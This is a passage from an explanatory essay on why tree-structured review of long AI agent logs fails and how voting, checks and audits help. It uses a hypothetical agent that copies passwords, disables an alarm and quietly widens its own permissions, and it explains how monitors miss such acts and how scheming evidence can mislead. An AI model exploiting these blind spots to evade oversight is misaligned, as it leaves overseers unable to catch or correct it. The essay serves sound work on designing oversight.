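Wu and colleagues began training with the passages at the start of a book, because the model can't practise merging until it has plausible summaries to merge. They then added the first merge, which together with the passages beneath it forms the "first subtree", and finally nodes from the whole tree. They treated each node as a separate task, so a passage summary that looked good at its own node could score well even if it left out something the next merge needed.

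### Ratings for 40 new books

For the test, Wu and colleagues took the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which were too recent to be in GPT-3's training data. Two labelers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and then rated each other's and the models' from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6 and more than 15% got a 5, but on average its summaries were much worse than the human ones. Many read like a list of events, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency.

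Summaries of whole books received lower ratings than summaries at any single level of the tree. This did not surprise Wu and colleagues, because a node's rating doesn't reflect mistakes made lower in the tree, while the rating of the whole-book summary reflects all of them. A company that judged its tree by the average grade of its reports would therefore overestimate the tree's quality.

Training on the whole tree brought no improvement over training on the first subtree alone, and the last full-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before it. This is partly encouraging, since a model trained on about a dozen passages and one merge could handle an entire book. But extra feedback on the upper nodes, where the accumulated errors show up, did not reduce those errors.

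Wu and colleagues suggest some reasons. Labelers agreed less when the summaries they had to merge were less coherent, so feedback on upper nodes was less reliable. Only about a third of the practice in full-tree training was on passages of the original text, although most nodes in a real tree summarize such passages. The best full-tree model had become worse at the lower levels while improving at the upper ones. None of this explains why the last model did worse at every level, and they could not rule out a bug or bad luck.

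They also tested whether another model could answer questions about a book from its summary. The model did better with the summaries one level below the top than with the final one, so the last merge removed useful details, though the lower summaries were also longer in total. In a small trial, they attached the question to every node and ran the whole tree again. They judged that the final summaries then contained correct answers to 29 of 100 questions, compared with 10 without the question attached. The company could likewise ask every reviewer to look for copied passwords, but it would have to think of the question first and rerun the whole tree for each new question.

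### Missing context, thin themes and unfamiliar inputs

In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for "their hand". The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model was given only the passage and wrote that she was asked for "her hand in marriage". This is a sensible guess without the context, and a labeler who compared the summary with the passage might well have accepted it. The error is also likely to be carried into later summaries, because a marriage proposal matters more to the plot than a dance. Similarly, in the company's log, a reviewer who sees the agent switch off an alarm may report sabotage if the instruction to do so is in a passage that someone else is reading.

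The model sometimes filled such gaps from its training data. When summarizing a prequel to *The Hunger Games*, it mentioned characters who appear only in the main trilogy. When Wu and colleagues gave it a version of *Harry Potter* with many of the names replaced, it still turned "you-know-who" into Voldemort.

Other failures occur when the evidence is spread across many small details. A novel may build up love or resentment through details that are each too minor for a chapter summary, even if together they are the book's main theme. Merging is good at finding the most important single item but bad at noticing when many small ones add up. Suppose each of the company's reviewers scores events for importance and passes only the highest-scoring one to the next level. If the copied password file scores 9 and nothing else scores above 5, it will reach the root. Now suppose that on 50 different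 nights the agent gives itself access to one more folder. Each change scores 1, and every passage contains a routine event that scores 2, so none of the 50 changes gets past the first reviewer.

A running count of permission changes would solve this problem, because reviewers can add up counts in stages without losing anything. But the company would have to know in advance that permission changes were worth counting. Wu and colleagues describe a related difficulty with mystery novels, where an early detail may matter only hundreds of pages later, long after the model has decided whether to keep it.

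The upper nodes had a further problem because they read summaries written by a model, while the bottom nodes read the book itself. During training, an earlier version of the model had usually written those summaries. Each round of training changed how the model wrote, so when it ran the whole tree itself, it had to merge summaries unlike those it had trained on. Wu and colleagues call this mismatch auto-induced distributional shift, and it is worse higher in the tree and later in the book. They did not measure its size, but found that more training on the lowest level generally led to better-rated summaries one level up. If the company replaced the model at its leaves with a better one, it would be wise to retest the merges too.

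### Grading against the direct input

Labelers judged whether each summary covered the important points, was accurate and made sense, based only on the text the model had been given at that node. Once a lower-level summary had turned the invitation to dance into a proposal, an upper-level summary that mentioned the proposal counted as accurate, and one that left it out might have lost marks for coverage.

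Grading of this kind limits how far a report can move from its own input, but the limit grows with the number of steps. Suppose that D measures the distance between two accounts and that going through an intermediate account is never shorter than going directly, as with distances on a map. If every report is within a distance t of its input, then after n steps

D(source, final report) ≤ t + t + … + t = nt

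For example, suppose checkers score how alarming each account is from 0 to 10, and pass any report that scores within 2 points of its input. The entry in passage 437 scores 9.

| Report | Score | Distance from its input | Distance from passage 437 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf (depth 3) | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Depth 2 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Depth 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Root (depth 0) | 1 | 2 | 8 |

Every report passes, but the verdict differs from the log by 8 points. A checker who compared the second report with passage 437 would already have rejected it.

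This is the worst case. If each shift of 2 points were equally likely to go up or down, the typical distance after four steps would be about 4 points, because random shifts partly cancel and their total grows with the square root of n. But reviewers with the same expectations tend to shift reports in the same direction, which brings the result closer to nt. To guarantee that the verdict stays within 2 points of the log, checkers would have to reject any report more than half a point from its input, and people may not be able to judge that finely.

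With no tolerance for error, the bound is zero, which is at least conceivable for accuracy. If every statement in each report strictly follows from that report's input, then every statement in the verdict follows from the log. The summary of *Pride and Prejudice* would have failed this check, because the passage alone did not establish that the request was for marriage. But an empty report would pass, since it contains nothing false, so checkers also have to judge coverage. This requires some tolerance, because they must decide which omissions are acceptable, and those decisions add up along the route.

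Wu and colleagues knew about this weakness and describe an alternative in which labelers would judge each summary against the whole part of the book it covers. Labelers would use the lower summaries only as an aid, and could look up the original text when those summaries were confusing or contradicted each other. The rating at the root would then measure the quality of the book summary. Wu and colleagues chose local grading because their models could not read enough text at once, and because the alternative would have complicated their software and made the labelers' work harder.

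But looking things up only when something seems confusing would not have saved the company, because the reports above passage 437 contain no contradiction and the phrase "one minor irregularity" is clear.

### Rewarding the final result

Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *MaxIM*, prove a version of the nt bound for information. They study a model that reads a long text in pieces and rewrites a short summary after each one. Let Y be what someone will later want to know, H everything the model has read, and Z the summary after n updates. The information lost is I(Y; H | Z), which is how much the full text could still tell a person about Y once they had read the summary. If each update loses at most ε of the information in the previous summary and the new piece, then

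I(Y; H | Z) ≤ nε

They also tested whether choosing the best update at each step gives the best final summary. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash read 338 scientific papers in 500-token pieces, updating a summary of at most 500 tokens up to 25 times per paper. Another copy of the model then answered multiple-choice questions from the final summary alone. It gained a point for each correct answer, lost a third of a point for each wrong one, and could decline to answer.

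| How the summarizing model was trained | Score |
|---|---|
| No training, only instructions | 31% |
| Imitating the best of eight updates at each step | 29% |
| Learning from the scores of current and later updates | 50% |
| The same, plus a reward for correct final answers | 66% |

Picking the best update at each step did slightly worse than no training. The next method used the same kind of score but also gave each update credit for how well later summaries scored, and it did 21 points better. Looking ahead may not account for the whole gap, since one method used imitation and the other used reinforcement learning. For details that appeared early in a paper, the score was 17% with instructions alone and 49% with the full method.

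GPT-3's training on books had no reward of this kind, because the nodes beneath a book summary weren't rewarded when the summary was good. The company could reward its reviewers for correct verdicts, but only on logs where it already knew the answer. In this experiment, a paper's first piece is rewritten up to 24 more times, so the losses from short-sighted choices are probably larger than they would be over the company's four nodes.

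### Letting a merge see the source

*BookAsSumQA* (2025) describes two standard ways to summarize a book too long for a model. In incremental updating, the model revises one running summary as it reads, as in the experiment above. In hierarchical merging, it summarizes the pieces separately and merges the results, as Wu and colleagues did. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmentation as Synthesis* (2026) favors merging in a tree because the number of times each passage is rewritten grows with the logarithm of the number of pieces. The first passage of the company's log would go through four summaries with tree merging, compared with 1,000 with incremental updating.

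Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, tried giving the model some of the original text each time it merged summaries. They summarized 194 recent books and 151 sets of US court documents with Llama 3.1, which can read 128,000 tokens at once, about 60 times as many as GPT-3. In the most successful version, a separate program picked out key sentences from each part of the text, and the model received these together with the summaries. In another version, the sentences replaced the summaries.

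The table shows results for books with the larger of two Llama models. Two columns are automatic scores, where higher is better. The last column comes from a hand check of every claim in the summaries of a single novel.

| Method | Agreement with an expert's summary | Agreement with the book | Correct claims, one novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass over the text, cut to fit | 35.2 | 57.9 | 60.0% |
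| Ordinary merging | 42.2 | 57.8 | 59.1% |
| Summaries plus original sentences | 45.6 | 58.5 | 72.7% |
| Original sentences only | 23.5 | 59.7 | 48.8% |

Adding original sentences modestly improved agreement with experts. The more striking gain in correct claims could easily be luck. The percentages are consistent with summaries of 22 claims each, and if so, ordinary merging and the improved version differed by three claims.

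Summaries built only from original text tended to dwell on casual dialogue and scene descriptions, yet they scored well for agreement with the book. One version that used only cited passages had the highest score on that measure, 78.4, but scored 21.8 for agreement with the expert. An evaluator who checks only whether a report's statements match the source may therefore prefer a report that misses the source's main points.

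Original text seems to work better for answering specific questions. *Fidelity Before Structure* (2026) found that keeping passages of long conversations word for word worked better than extracting structured notes from them, and that summaries written by a language model also lost specific details. The company's evaluator needs summaries to know what the agent did overall, and the log entry to know exactly where one file went.

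*SPD-RAG* (2026), a system that answers questions from many documents, has adopted Ou and Lapata's remedy for its own merging. *DTCRS* (2026), by contrast, cites earlier work for the view that slight inventions in repeated summaries don't affect answers much. That may be true of typical questions, but it is less reassuring when the answer depends on one sentence in a million words.

### Ten minutes on someone else's program

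Ought ran trials with people that show what happens when workers have very little time to understand what they have been given. From September to November 2018, it ran a relay in which programmers solved problems from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that require both mathematical insight and working code. Each player had ten minutes with a shared notes document and program, then passed both to someone new. Nobody had to shorten anything, and every player could see the original problem.

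The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. They worked for 48 hours in total, or 72 minutes per problem on average. A volunteer working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem, which means many problems got about as much time as a single person would have taken. However, Ought did not carefully compare the group with people working alone, and the volunteers might have improved with practice.

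One player recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step, and sometimes spending the whole ten-minute turn reading. Progress was easier when an earlier player had left a job that a newcomer could do without understanding the whole problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Some players spent their turns tidying the notes and writing next steps for others.

In the longest chain, 41 people made substantial progress on one problem, but a mistake in a single line of code survived to the end. Every player could have looked at that line, but finding the mistake in ten minutes would have required understanding most of the program. Access to the full record is therefore not enough if reviewers don't have time to use it.

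### Judging one step of an argument

Ought's next trial was closer to a tree of local checks. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) asked whether people can tell if a claim about a text is true when each of them sees only one step of the argument for it. An expert read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it that they were at least 90% sure was true or at least 90% sure was false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotes from the review. A second expert added quotes that counted against each step.

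Judges saw one step and estimated how likely it was to hold. At least four people judged each step, and a claim counted as true only if all its steps passed. The analysis covered 49 claims and 2,722 judgments.

| What the judges had to go on | True claims accepted | Accepted claims that were true | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 8% | 100% | 55% |
| The claim and quotes | 36% | 82% | 65% |
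| The claim, subclaims and quotes | 42% | 91% | 69% |

The full arguments helped judges do better than guessing, but these figures overstate how well the method works because Ought chose the rules for combining judgments after seeing the data. It picked the rules that accepted the most true claims while keeping false ones rare. With another reasonable rule, only 60% of the accepted claims were true and 59% of the verdicts were correct. The results also don't show that adding subclaims worked better than using quotes alone.

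The method was fragile because judges disagreed widely about single steps. They also tended to believe what they read, and on average gave most claims, including false ones, more than a 50% chance of being true. The rule that worked best for full arguments nearly gave every judge a veto. With about 32 judgments per argument, one sceptical judge could cause a true claim to be rejected, and more than half of the true claims were rejected. The disagreement also limits the nt bound in practice, because checkers who disagree this much cannot enforce a small t.

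Ought looked at nine false claims that had passed under one of the rules. In eight, judges had failed to notice that evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited about its spread. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. No quote could show judges that evidence was missing.

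Quotes could also mislead out of context. The words "kids" and "brats" made it plausible that a film was about high-school activists, although the full review made clear that they were adults. True claims also failed when a review supported them only through the overall effect of a long passage. A short quote could not convey that effect, just as a chapter summary cannot convey a slow buildup of resentment.

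Ought's staff wrote the claims themselves and chose ones that suited small arguments, so claims in general may be harder to judge this way.

### Subtasks that lose or keep the hard question

All these trials assumed the task had been split well, but a bad split can ruin a review before anyone starts reading. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) points out that rewarding agents for solving their subtasks doesn't show whether those were the right subtasks to create.

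*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes such a failure. A model split problems into subtasks and sent some of them to people. One problem was to decide whether an AI assistant in a conversation was being deceptive. The model wrote subtasks about the topic of the conversation, such as what sources supported a statement, but none about whether the assistant was deceiving the user. People could have answered every subtask perfectly without addressing the original question.

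Delegation also lowered accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, from 50% to 8.3%. These figures fit a drop from six correct answers out of 12 to one, so the sample may have been tiny. Some problems had been split into 10 to 14 subtasks. The proposed remedies are to create no more than five or six and always to include the step that settles the answer.

Even a good split may leave parts that are hard to judge. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, consider a future in which AI agents do much of the research on whether the next AI system is safe. One subtask might be deciding how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about a different model. Experts could disagree about this however small the subtask is, but most proposals for scalable oversight assume that one person can give a clear and correct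 answer. Bowkis and colleagues still think decomposition is useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but how often that is true of safety research is, in their view, an open question.

They also expect training to make the remaining errors harder to find. An agent that learns from human approval will tend to stop making the errors that reviewers notice but keep making the ones they miss. By the same reasoning, a model trained on local grades would keep making the errors that local checks can't detect.

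Their other objection concerns how the parts fit together. Suppose ten research papers each give some evidence that a new AI system is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). If all ten rely on the same theory of how such systems behave, an error in that theory may make them all wrong, even though each is sound on its own terms.

A calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose the chance of scheming is 10% before anyone reads the papers. Each paper is certain to report a good result if the system is not scheming, and has a 50% chance of doing so if it is. If the papers are independent, ten good results lower the chance of scheming to

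0.1 × 0.5^10 / (0.1 × 0.5^10 + 0.9) ≈ 0.01%

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong and that all ten papers would report good results whether or not the system was scheming. The chance of ten good results from a scheming system rises from 0.5^10, or about 0.1%, to 0.9 × 0.5^10 + 0.1, or about 10.1%. The chance of scheming is then 1.1%, about a hundred times higher than before. More papers based on the same theory would hardly lower it.

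In a task tree, the person who combines the evidence may not know that the papers share a theory. Each reviewer can report a paper's result accurately but leave out the assumption behind it, which looks like background to someone reading only one paper. Bowkis and colleagues argue that no existing method satisfactorily recombines uncertain answers that are related in this way.

They suggest, for example, having one agent condense a large body of research into a few new papers, then scoring these by how well another agent can use them to predict the original research's conclusions. This would test the condensed version against the source instead of an intermediate summary, but it could still miss an assumption that isn't stated in any of the original papers.

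## Repetition, voting and verification

One way to make an unreliable step more reliable is to do it several times and compare the results. Three reviewers could each summarize passage 437, and the company could pass on whatever at least two of them reported. This triples the work, but it can make failures hundreds of times rarer if the reviewers fail independently.

### Voting among three agents

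In 2016, Paul Christiano proposed a remedy of this kind, reliability amplification, for the method that became iterated amplification. Combining agents makes them more capable but less reliable. If an answer depends on ten agents and each fails 1% of the time, the answer fails almost 10% of the time. When developers train a new model on such answers and repeat the process, the failure rate can soon approach 100%. Christiano intended reliability amplification to bring the failure rate back down between rounds.

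In his scheme, three copies of an agent discuss a decision and each proposes an action. Each copy then votes for all the proposals it approves of, and the system picks at random among those with the most votes. If each copy fails independently with probability e, the probability that at least two fail is

3e²(1 − e) + e³ = 3e² − 2e³

or about 3e² when e is small. A failure rate of 1% would fall to 0.03%.

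This assumes that two sound copies always outvote a bad one. Exactly one copy fails about 3e of the time, and picking a proposal at random would then choose the bad one a third of the time, which leaves the failure rate at e. Voting helps because the sound copies can recognize a bad proposal. If the bad proposal still wins 10% of those votes, a failure rate of 1% falls only to about 0.33%, though more rounds of voting could lower it further.

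Even perfect voting may not remove errors as fast as combining agents adds them. Suppose that each round of combining multiplies the failure rate, e, by ten. Combining and then voting turns e into about 3 × (10e)² = 300e², which is an improvement only if e is below 1/300. One round lowers a failure rate of 0.1% to 0.03%, but raises a rate of 1% to about 3%.

Christiano's scheme needs the copies to agree on one good answer even when many answers are good. Suppose 99 answers are good, one is bad, and each copy picks among the 100 at random. The three copies will usually propose three different answers, and if they can't tell which answers are bad, voting cannot bring the failure rate below 1%. The company's reviewers would have a similar problem, because three good summaries of passage 437 will differ in wording and content.

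The copies also need roughly equal abilities, since a much cleverer malicious copy could persuade the other two. They need enough time, because discussing proposals leaves less time for the task. In a long task, they must agree on a plan that any of them could continue. Otherwise, once they take the first step of one copy's plan, the other two may not know what to do next.

A more basic objection is that some inputs are much harder than others. If each copy fails 60% of the time on a certain question, the majority fails 65% of the time. Suppose reviewers fail 0.1% of the time on 99 passages out of 100 and 60% of the time on the other one. Their average failure rate is 0.7%, and the formula gives 0.015% after voting. The actual rate would be 0.65%, because almost all the failures come from the hard passage. Christiano treated inputs that reliably cause failures as a separate problem, which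 he called security amplification.

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured this effect by having two small models answer the 198 science questions in GPQA Diamond 64 times each. Taking the majority answer instead of a single one made a correct result less likely on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5 7B and on 65.7% for Llama 3 8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34% to 37% for Qwen and from 27% to 31% for Llama, because voting helped a lot on a few questions. The harm would probably be less common on easier material, since these questions were very hard for the models. But most reviewers may get an unusual event in a log wrong.

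### Mistakes in counting the votes

A person or model also has to count the votes, which in the company's tree means reading three reports and deciding what most of them say. In his 1952 lectures *Probabilistic Logics*, John von Neumann studied how to build a reliable machine from unreliable parts, including unreliable vote counters. One of his basic parts was a majority gate, which takes three inputs and outputs the value that at least two of them share.

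Let g be the probability that the gate malfunctions and w the probability that any one input is wrong, with all failures independent. Most of the inputs are wrong with probability 3w² − 2w³. The output is wrong if most inputs are wrong and the gate works, or if most are right and the gate malfunctions, so its error rate is

w* = g + (1 − 2g)(3w² − 2w³)

The formula applies again when the outputs of three such gates feed into another gate. The table shows the results over several levels of voting for one gate error below 1/6 and one above it.

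| Levels of voting | Gate error 8%, inputs start at 30% | Gate error 20%, inputs start at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 10% |
| 1 | 26% | 22% |
| 2 | 22% | 27% |
| 3 | 19% | 31% |
| 4 | 16% | 34% |
| Limit | 11% | 50% |

The threshold is a gate error of 1/6, or about 17%. At or above it, the output ends up no better than a coin toss, however good the inputs were. Below it, if the inputs start out right more often than not, the error rate settles at

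w = ½ × (1 − √((1 − 6g)/(1 − 2g)))

For a gate error of 8%, this is 10.7%. *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation* (Evans and Schulman, 2003) later gave the exact threshold for formulas built from gates with any odd number of inputs.

The final error rate is at least as high as the gate's own, because nothing corrects the last gate. This matters to the company even far below the threshold. If each reviewer fails 0.1% of the time and the person who compares their reports also fails 0.1% of the time, the result still fails about 0.1% of the time, and the company has paid for three reviewers without gaining anything. Voting helps only if the step that counts the votes is much more reliable than the individual voters.

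The threshold of 1/6 also applies only when the three inputs are supposed to be identical. A real computation also has to combine different inputs, and errors add up at the gates that do this. Von Neumann called his construction for general networks impractical. It needed a gate error below 0.73% and roughly tripled the number of gates for every step added to the longest chain.

### A million steps without an error

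Computers can count votes almost perfectly when answers must match exactly. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of voting in a system called MAKER and tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

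MAKER splits the task into the smallest possible steps, so each call to the model makes a single move. The model receives the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and it returns the next move and the new position. The system samples answers for each step until one has k more votes than any other, then passes the winning position to the next step.

It also discards answers that are very long or in the wrong format before counting votes, since either can mean that the model has become confused. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, while shorter ones were wrong about once in a thousand. Long answers were so rare that discarding them barely changed the average error rate. But discarding both kinds of answer reduced the number of steps where the first two votes were both wrong, which can lead voting to choose a wrong answer.

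If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

With an error rate of 0.1% per answer, this gives the following results for the 20-disk puzzle.

| Lead required (k) | Chance that a step goes wrong | Chance that the whole solution is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 35% |
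| 3 | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

Each extra vote in the required lead, k, makes errors about a thousand times rarer, so k only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of steps. Meyerson and colleagues used k = 3 and a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, and the system completed all the moves without an error. In an earlier test, they ran the model twice on the same 10,000 steps and found no step that both runs got wrong. In the full run, however, one step took 18 rounds to settle for no apparent reason.

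The puzzle suits voting unusually well. Every step has one right answer under the given strategy, and a program can check whether two answers match. The position of the disks contains all the information needed for the next step, so none is lost at a handoff. The steps are also about equally difficult, and the researchers knew the right answers in advance, so they could measure the error rate before choosing k.

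A reviewer's summary has none of these advantages. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a language model could decide whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing, but then an unreliable model would again be counting the votes. The company could instead ask its reviewers yes-or-no questions, such as whether a passage mentions a file sent to an unlisted address. Votes on the answers are easy to count, but the company would again have to think of the questions in advance.

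Meyerson and colleagues distinguish carrying out a known strategy from having the insight to find one, and they tested only the first. In preliminary experiments, they also had agents vote on how to split a problem, and the results on multiplying large numbers were promising. Whether most important problems can be split into steps this small is still an open question.

### Checking every node

The company could also have someone check each report and send it back if it fails. Aksu shows how much such a check is worth. Suppose that a checker accepts a right report with probability a and a wrong one with probability b. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an accepted report is right are

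odds after = odds before × a/b

In Aksu's example, the checker accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, so each acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by four. An answer that starts with a 55% chance of being right reaches 83% after one acceptance, 95% after two and 99.92% after five. Reaching 99.9% by majority vote alone would take about 1,400 answers, because at a 55% success rate right answers only slightly outnumber wrong ones on average.

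Aksu's rule is that keeping a tree of N nodes to an overall error rate of at most D requires each node to fail at most D/N of the time, given correct inputs. Strictly, this condition is sufficient but not necessary. It follows from the upper limit given earlier for a chain's chance of failure, so it holds even if failures at different nodes are related. Under the rule, keeping the chance of any failure among the company's 1,111 nodes to at most 1% would require each node to fail at most once in 111,100 reports.

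If reports start with a 0.1% error rate and each check multiplies the odds that a report is correct by four, four checks per node are enough. The number of checks per node grows only with the logarithm of the number of nodes, but each round of checks means rereading 1.11 million words, which takes about 77 hours. If each checker rejects 20% of correct reports, only 41% of correct reports would pass all four checks, and reviewers would have to write about 2.4 drafts for each one that passes.

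These figures hold only if each check adds new evidence. If a checker accepts wrong reports as often as right ones, a/b is 1 and the check achieves nothing. This can happen for one kind of error even when the checker is good on average. For example, a checker who considers "one minor irregularity" a fair summary of "one file went to an unlisted address" will approve that summary every time, and so will three more checkers who share that view.

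### How often models fail together

Without voting, the company's tree had a 67% chance of at least one node failing when each node failed 0.1% of the time. Now suppose three copies of a model, each with that failure rate, do the work at every node, and a program counts their votes without error. The table shows how the chance of at least one node failing depends on the share of a copy's failures that affect all three copies at once.

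| Share of failures common to all copies | Chance of any failure in the tree |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| 1% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 50% | 43% |
| All | 67% |

If a tenth of the failures are shared, voting leaves an 11% risk, about 30 times what the formula for independent failures predicts. Adding copies would hardly help, because the shared failures alone account for 10.5 percentage points of that risk.

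A tenth may be optimistic. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the 1,000 items. Since each model was wrong about 32% of the time, around 16% of a typical model's errors were on items that every other model also got wrong. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with more than 99.9% for independent judges with the same error rates.

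Kohli summarizes the overlap as a number of effective votes:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

where n is the number of judges and r the average correlation between their errors. With r = 0.39, nine judges are worth 2.2 independent ones, and no number of judges with the same correlation would be worth more than 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as its best member (71.8%), and on another dataset it did 6.5 points worse than its best member. The right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and Kohli deliberately included items that divided them. Some of the models' shared errors may therefore be defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence.

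The pattern also appears in questions with clearer answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues also found that a model used as a judge overrates models weaker than itself, because it marks their errors as correct when it makes the same ones.

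Comparing models in pairs can still understate how often a whole group fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all failed on 5.2% of the problems in a mathematics benchmark, while a statistical model based on the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3%. Voting could not have been right on more than 94.8% of the problems, because every model was wrong on the rest. The 5.2% comes from only 17 problems, though, so a few faulty answer keys would change it noticeably.

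#### Different prompts and different models

Repeating one model is the simplest kind of voting, but it sometimes lowers accuracy. *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026) reports that a majority vote among three runs of Gemini scored 77.4% on questions about videos, while a single call scored 78.5%. The runs misread the videos in the same ways, such as counting one object twice when it appeared in two shots. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that giving each copy a different strategy did not help in competition mathematics.

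Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two models with their reasoning mode switched on and off. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match in all ten comparisons. For one model on a set of mathematics problems, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51%. But reasoning also made the models more accurate, and questions where fewer than half the answers were right became 2.7 times rarer. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so relative to the room left for improvement, voting helped about as much as it did with reasoning off.

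Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers both accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation r, the rate is

p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If two checkers each accepted 10% of false claims and their errors were independent, both would accept the same false claim 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.36, which Gorbett and colleagues found within model families, this rises to 4.2%. With 0.26, the correlation for models from different families, it is 3.3%. Halving each checker's error rate would help more than using different families, reducing the rate to 2.0% even if the correlation stayed at 0.36.

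Their measurements agree with this. The models' verdicts came from probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the rate of shared errors from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of probe, but raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. A company choosing a second checker should therefore care more about the model's accuracy than about who made it.

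Gorbett and colleagues can also prove that some shared errors exist without knowing the right answers. They ask both models about two statements, exactly one of which must be true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both statements, they have both accepted something false. But if both accept the false statement and reject the true one, the test can't distinguish their shared error from correct agreement.

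Shared errors are especially worrying when they point in the same direction. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critique of Christiano's approach, notes that copies of an agent could steer the person they advise without colluding, because they share a bias. As with the relayed texts on sweeteners, averaging more copies would not remove the bias.

### When the majority discards the finding

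A majority vote gives the right answer only when that answer is also the most common one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so on about 14% of the questions a model gave the right answer but the vote did not select it.

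Rare details in a log are likely to suffer the same fate. Suppose that each of three reviewers independently has a 30% chance of mentioning the copied password file. At least two of them mention it with probability

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216

so voting lowers the chance that the file gets through from 30% to 22%. If the company instead passes on anything that at least one reviewer mentions, the chance is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. The table also includes MAKER's rule, under which the company would keep adding reviewers until one side led by three votes.

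| Chance that one reviewer mentions the detail | Majority of three | Lead of three votes | Any mention among three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 22% | 7% | 66% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 88% |
| 80% | 90% | 98% | 99% |

MAKER's voting rule, which a model used to complete a million moves, works when the right answer is the most likely one at every step. For an unusual detail, such as the password file, the most likely answer may be to leave it out. If most reviewers overlooked the file, the rule would almost always omit it.

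If each of the four nodes keeps the event 80% of the time, as assumed earlier, the event reaches the verdict 41% of the time with one reviewer per node. With three reviewers per node, it reaches the verdict 64% of the time under majority voting and 97% of the time if any mention counts. These figures again assume that errors are independent. If three copies of one model always overlook the same things, the any-mention rule does no better than a single copy. If the copies behave identically half the time and independently otherwise, a detail that each keeps 30% of the time survives 48% of the time under that rule.

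The any-mention rule also passes on every event that a reviewer invents. Suppose one leaf report in 100 describes a suspicious event that never happened. A single reviewer per passage would produce about ten false alarms in the whole log, and three reviewers with the any-mention rule about 30. A majority rule would remove nearly all of them, because two reviewers would have to invent the same event independently.

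Thirty false alarms are manageable if someone checks them early, because rereading 30 passages takes about two hours, compared with 70 hours for the whole log. If nobody checks them, a reviewer higher up receives 30 false reports and perhaps one real one, and may reasonably conclude that such reports are usually wrong.

Three reports on every passage would also give the next reviewer 3,000 words to read instead of 1,000. If someone first cut them back to 100 words per passage, that person could still leave out the password file. The company could avoid this by keeping a separate list of unusual events and passing it up in full. At 20 words per event, 30 false alarms and one real incident would take up about 620 words, which the reviewer at the root could read in less than three minutes.

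## Checking a report against samples of its source

Voting and node-by-node checks take place inside the tree. An evaluator who has received the verdict can also read the log, but only a small part of it. The company should keep every reviewer's report on file so that the evaluator can see how reviewers handled a passage at each level of the tree.

### Random audits

The simplest method is to pick passages at random and read each one, followed by the four reports that cover it. Unlike a local check, this compares every report on the route with the original passage, so it shows the node where a detail disappeared or changed. A passage and its four reports come to about 1,400 words, or six minutes of reading.

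Suppose that reviewers have misreported a fraction q of the passages. The chance that n random passages are all sound is (1 − q)^n. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one misreported passage, the evaluator needs

(1 − q)^n ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q) ≈ 3/q

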